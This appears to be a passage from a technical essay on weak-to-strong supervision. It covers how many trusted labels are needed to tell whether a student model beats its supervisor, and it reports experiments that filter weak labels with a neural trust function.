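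Li and Cai find that choosing between supervisors requires each supervisor's noise to be unrelated to the predictions of the *other* supervisors' students. The usual independence assumption is wrong for this purpose too. With at least three supervisors, the correct assumption leaves one number to estimate from trusted labels before one can choose the best mixture, but the gains themselves remain unknown.

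Some methods get more out of agreement by adding other information. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines it with logical constraints between tasks. For example, if an item can't be both a city and an animal, and classifiers label it as both, at least one of them is wrong. On four datasets, the paper's estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies. The method would presumably miss a mistake that all the classifiers share and that breaks no constraint.

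*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) estimates a model's accuracy by how often it agrees with other models. If a student's accuracy were estimated by its agreement with its supervisor, the estimate would be too high whenever the student copies more errors than it corrects.

### The price of a trusted label

Trusted labels on $n$ randomly chosen examples are enough to estimate the unknown overlap, $\mathbb{E}[yq]$, where $y$ is the true label and $q$ is the difference between the two models' predictions. The estimate is the average of $yq$ over these examples, and subtracting twice this average from the computable part gives an estimate of the gain that is unbiased whatever the true labels are. To reduce the noise, one can first subtract a good existing prediction from each label, then add back that prediction's own overlap with $q$,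 which can be computed without labels.

The number of labels needed to tell whether the gain is positive or negative is of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\,\log\frac1\delta,$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the gain, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise in the labels, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of getting the sign wrong. Halving the gain quadruples the cost, while reducing the chance of error from 10% to 1% only about doubles it by this formula. In Li and Cai's simplest case, with $\gamma = 0.25$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the exact answer is about 105 labels.

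Their simulations are consistent with this. When the students discarded the same thing from each supervisor's labels, between 100 and 110 labels were enough to get every sign right with 90% probability, even for 256 supervisors. When the discarded parts were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256, which is still far fewer than a separate set for each supervisor would require.

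If an evaluator uses the same labels to estimate 32 gains and reports the largest with an ordinary confidence interval, the interval is too optimistic, because the largest estimate is partly due to luck. Li and Cai confirmed this in a simulation where all 32 true gains were zero. The evaluator needs either a wider interval that accounts for all 32 estimates or fresh labels to re-estimate the selected gain.

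Choosing the best mixture of $m$ supervisors with $n$ trusted labels gives an expected excess error of roughly $\sigma^2(m-1)/n$, regardless of how many features the student has. With five supervisors and 400 labels, the excess is about 0.01 when $\sigma$ is 1. The formula leaves out some variation in the truth, which adds to the noise unless a reference prediction explains it.

The same labels could also train the strong model directly. Weak supervision works better when there are few true labels relative to the number of features that matter for the task, and when some mixture of supervisors already captures most of the truth. In one simulation where a few features carried most of the signal, a well-tuned model trained only on true labels outperformed weak supervision after a few dozen labels.

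A random sample of labeled examples may also miss rare kinds of input. If a supervisor fails on a type of example that makes up 1% of the data, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen examples include none of that type. Li and Cai don't analyze how to choose which examples to label, and they leave open the case of losses other than squared error. Their results on mixtures assume that all supervisors share one linear training rule, such as fitting a new head on a frozen network with fixed settings. All their experiments are synthetic. The basic formula for the gain, however, is plain algebra and holds for any two models, including fully fine-tuned ones.

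### Checking disagreements on yes-or-no questions

On yes-or-no questions, the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor is $D(2p-1)$, where $D$ is the share of questions on which the two disagree and $p$ is the share of those disagreements on which the student is right. An evaluator can estimate $D$ almost exactly from a large unlabeled pool, and so can use every trusted label to estimate $p$.

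Suppose the models disagree on 15% of a large pool, and someone checks 100 randomly chosen disagreements and finds the student right on 80. The estimated gain is $0.15 \times 0.6$, or nine points, and its standard error is

$$2D\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.3\times\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{100}} = 0.012,$$

or 1.2 points. If the same person checked 100 random items from the whole pool, only about 15 would be disagreements, and the standard error would be about 3.8 points. Matching the precision of the 100 targeted checks would take nearly 1,000 random ones.

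The sign of the gain is cheaper still, because it depends only on whether $p$ is above one half. If one goes by the majority of the $n$ checks, a standard bound puts the chance of a wrong verdict below $\delta$ once

$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{(2p-1)^2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is 17 checks if the student is right on 80% of disagreements and about 600 if it is right on 55%. The formula has the same form as Li and Cai's, with $2p-1$ in place of the gain. It doesn't include $D$, so for a given $p$, establishing the sign takes the same number of checks whether the two models disagree on 1% of questions or on half.

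With more than two possible answers, the checker also has to record when both models are wrong, and count those items for neither.

These checks measure the difference in accuracy but not the accuracy of either model, which also depends on how many of the shared answers are wrong. They also may not settle which model has the higher F1 score, a common measure for rare classes. F1 is twice the number of correctly identified positives, divided by the number of actual positives plus the number of positive predictions. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten items, four of them actually positive. Two models disagree on three items, and one of the models answers "positive" on all three and is right once. The models agree on "positive" for three other items and on "negative" for the remaining four.

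| Where the other three true positives are | F1, model that says "positive" | F1, model that says "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Among the agreed negatives | 0.20 | 0 |
| Among the agreed positives | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The second model is ten points more accurate in both cases, but the F1 ranking reverses from one case to the other. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues then examined 3,200 pairs of existing classifiers on batches of 500 items. For 79% of pairs, labeling the items on which the two classifiers disagreed, about 55 per batch, was enough to choose a model within 0.01 of the better F1 score. The rest also required labels for some items on which the classifiers agreed. The average total was 75 labels, or 121 to determine the ranking exactly. The pairs weren't supervisors and students, and the guarantee assumes that every label is correct.

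### When nobody can label the disputed items

Correct labels may be hardest to get where the supervisor and student disagree. The two will often agree on easy questions, so the questions they disagree on are likely to be harder than average for a human checker too. If the supervisor stands in for the best available human judgment, it isn't obvious who could correct it.

Random mistakes by the checkers shrink the estimated gain but don't change its sign, as long as the checkers are right more than half the time. If they pick the wrong side on 20% of disputed items regardless of which model is right, a student that is right on 80% of them appears to be right on 68%, and the estimated gain falls from nine points to 5.4. Someone who knows the checkers' error rate can correct the estimate.

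Checking mistakes that favor one model are worse. Suppose the checkers share the supervisor's misconceptions and reject half of the student's correct answers, but make no other mistakes. The student then appears right on only 40% of disagreements, and a real gain of nine points looks like a loss of three. More checks make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. Li and Cai likewise argue, for squared error, that if trusted labels have an unknown bias, no number of them can separate the bias from the truth.

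Checkers could decline to judge items they are unsure about, but dropping these items assumes that the student does as well on them as on the rest. Suppose that, of 100 disagreements, the checkers side with the student on 48 and with the supervisor on 12, and can't decide on 40. The student could be right on anywhere from 48 to 88, so the gain lies between −0.6 and 11.4 points. Ignoring the undecided items would again give an estimate of nine points and would hide this uncertainty.

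### Predicting which weak labels to trust

One can train a model to predict which weak labels are right instead of checking them by hand. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this with a "neural trust function", a small network that takes as input the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of its answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. They then train the student only on the weak labels with the highest probabilities.

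The trust network needs true labels for training, but they don't have to come from the task it is applied to. For multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers trained it on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and applied it to five other datasets. For mathematics, they trained it on one set of problems and applied it to a harder set. For chess, they trained it on labeled puzzles from the same collection. Between 95% and 98% of the selected labels were correct in every setting except one in mathematics, where 69% were correct.

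The table shows accuracies in percent for some of the students. The number of training examples is the same in the last three columns.

| Task | Supervisor | Student | Supervisor alone | Student before training | Random weak labels | Highest-scoring weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
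| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess | OLMo2-1B | OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On multiple-choice questions, the filtered students were statistically indistinguishable from students trained on true labels in five of eight settings and better in one. In chess, the filtered students were better in four of eight settings and indistinguishable in one, but the larger OLMo students still did far worse than those trained on true labels.

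Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a recovery percentage that differs from PGR because it starts from the student's accuracy before training instead of the supervisor's accuracy. For OLMo2-13B on multiple-choice questions, random weak labels recover 12% by their measure, but the PGR is 83% because the untrained student was already far more accurate than its supervisor. Filtering the labels raises these figures to 96% and 99%, respectively. In chess, where untrained models score zero, the same student's recovery with filtered labels is higher by their measure (76%) than by PGR (50%).

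Filtering selects examples as well as labels, which helps explain how students could do better than with true labels. The trust network tends to select easier chess puzzles. When the researchers picked random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty, the smaller students improved but the larger ones didn't. They also kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the dataset's answers, which changed less than 5% of the labels. The students still did about as well as or better than those trained on randomly chosen true labels, so most of the benefit comes from which puzzles were selected.

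The replacement made students 0.1 to 1.8 points worse, which suggests that some of the dataset's "true" answers were inferior. When the trust network gave a high rating to a supervisor's move that the dataset marked wrong, Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, often ranked that move above the dataset's. An evaluator who relied on the dataset would have counted those moves as supervisor errors, and few tasks have a judge as reliable as Stockfish to reveal the mistake.

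Trust scores could also help estimate the gain, although Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't use them this way. On a yes-or-no question where the models disagree, the probability that the student is right is one minus the probability that the supervisor is right, so the average score on disagreements gives an estimate of $p$. But the scores would have to be accurate on disagreements, and a network that is well calibrated overall may be miscalibrated there. If the models disagree on 15% of questions, scores that average ten points too high on those questions would lower the estimated gain by three points.

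A small labeled sample from the new task can check the scores. To choose a cutoff, Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure the error rate $\hat r$ among the $n$ sample items above it and require

$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \le 10\%.$$

For 95% confidence, this takes at least 150 labeled items above the cutoff, even if all of them are correct. In their test, the rule kept 16% of the weak labels, with an actual error rate below 10%. They tried many cutoffs without widening the margin, so the stated confidence is somewhat too high. The trust network also became less reliable when they moved it to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Someone without true labels would most need it to work after such a move.
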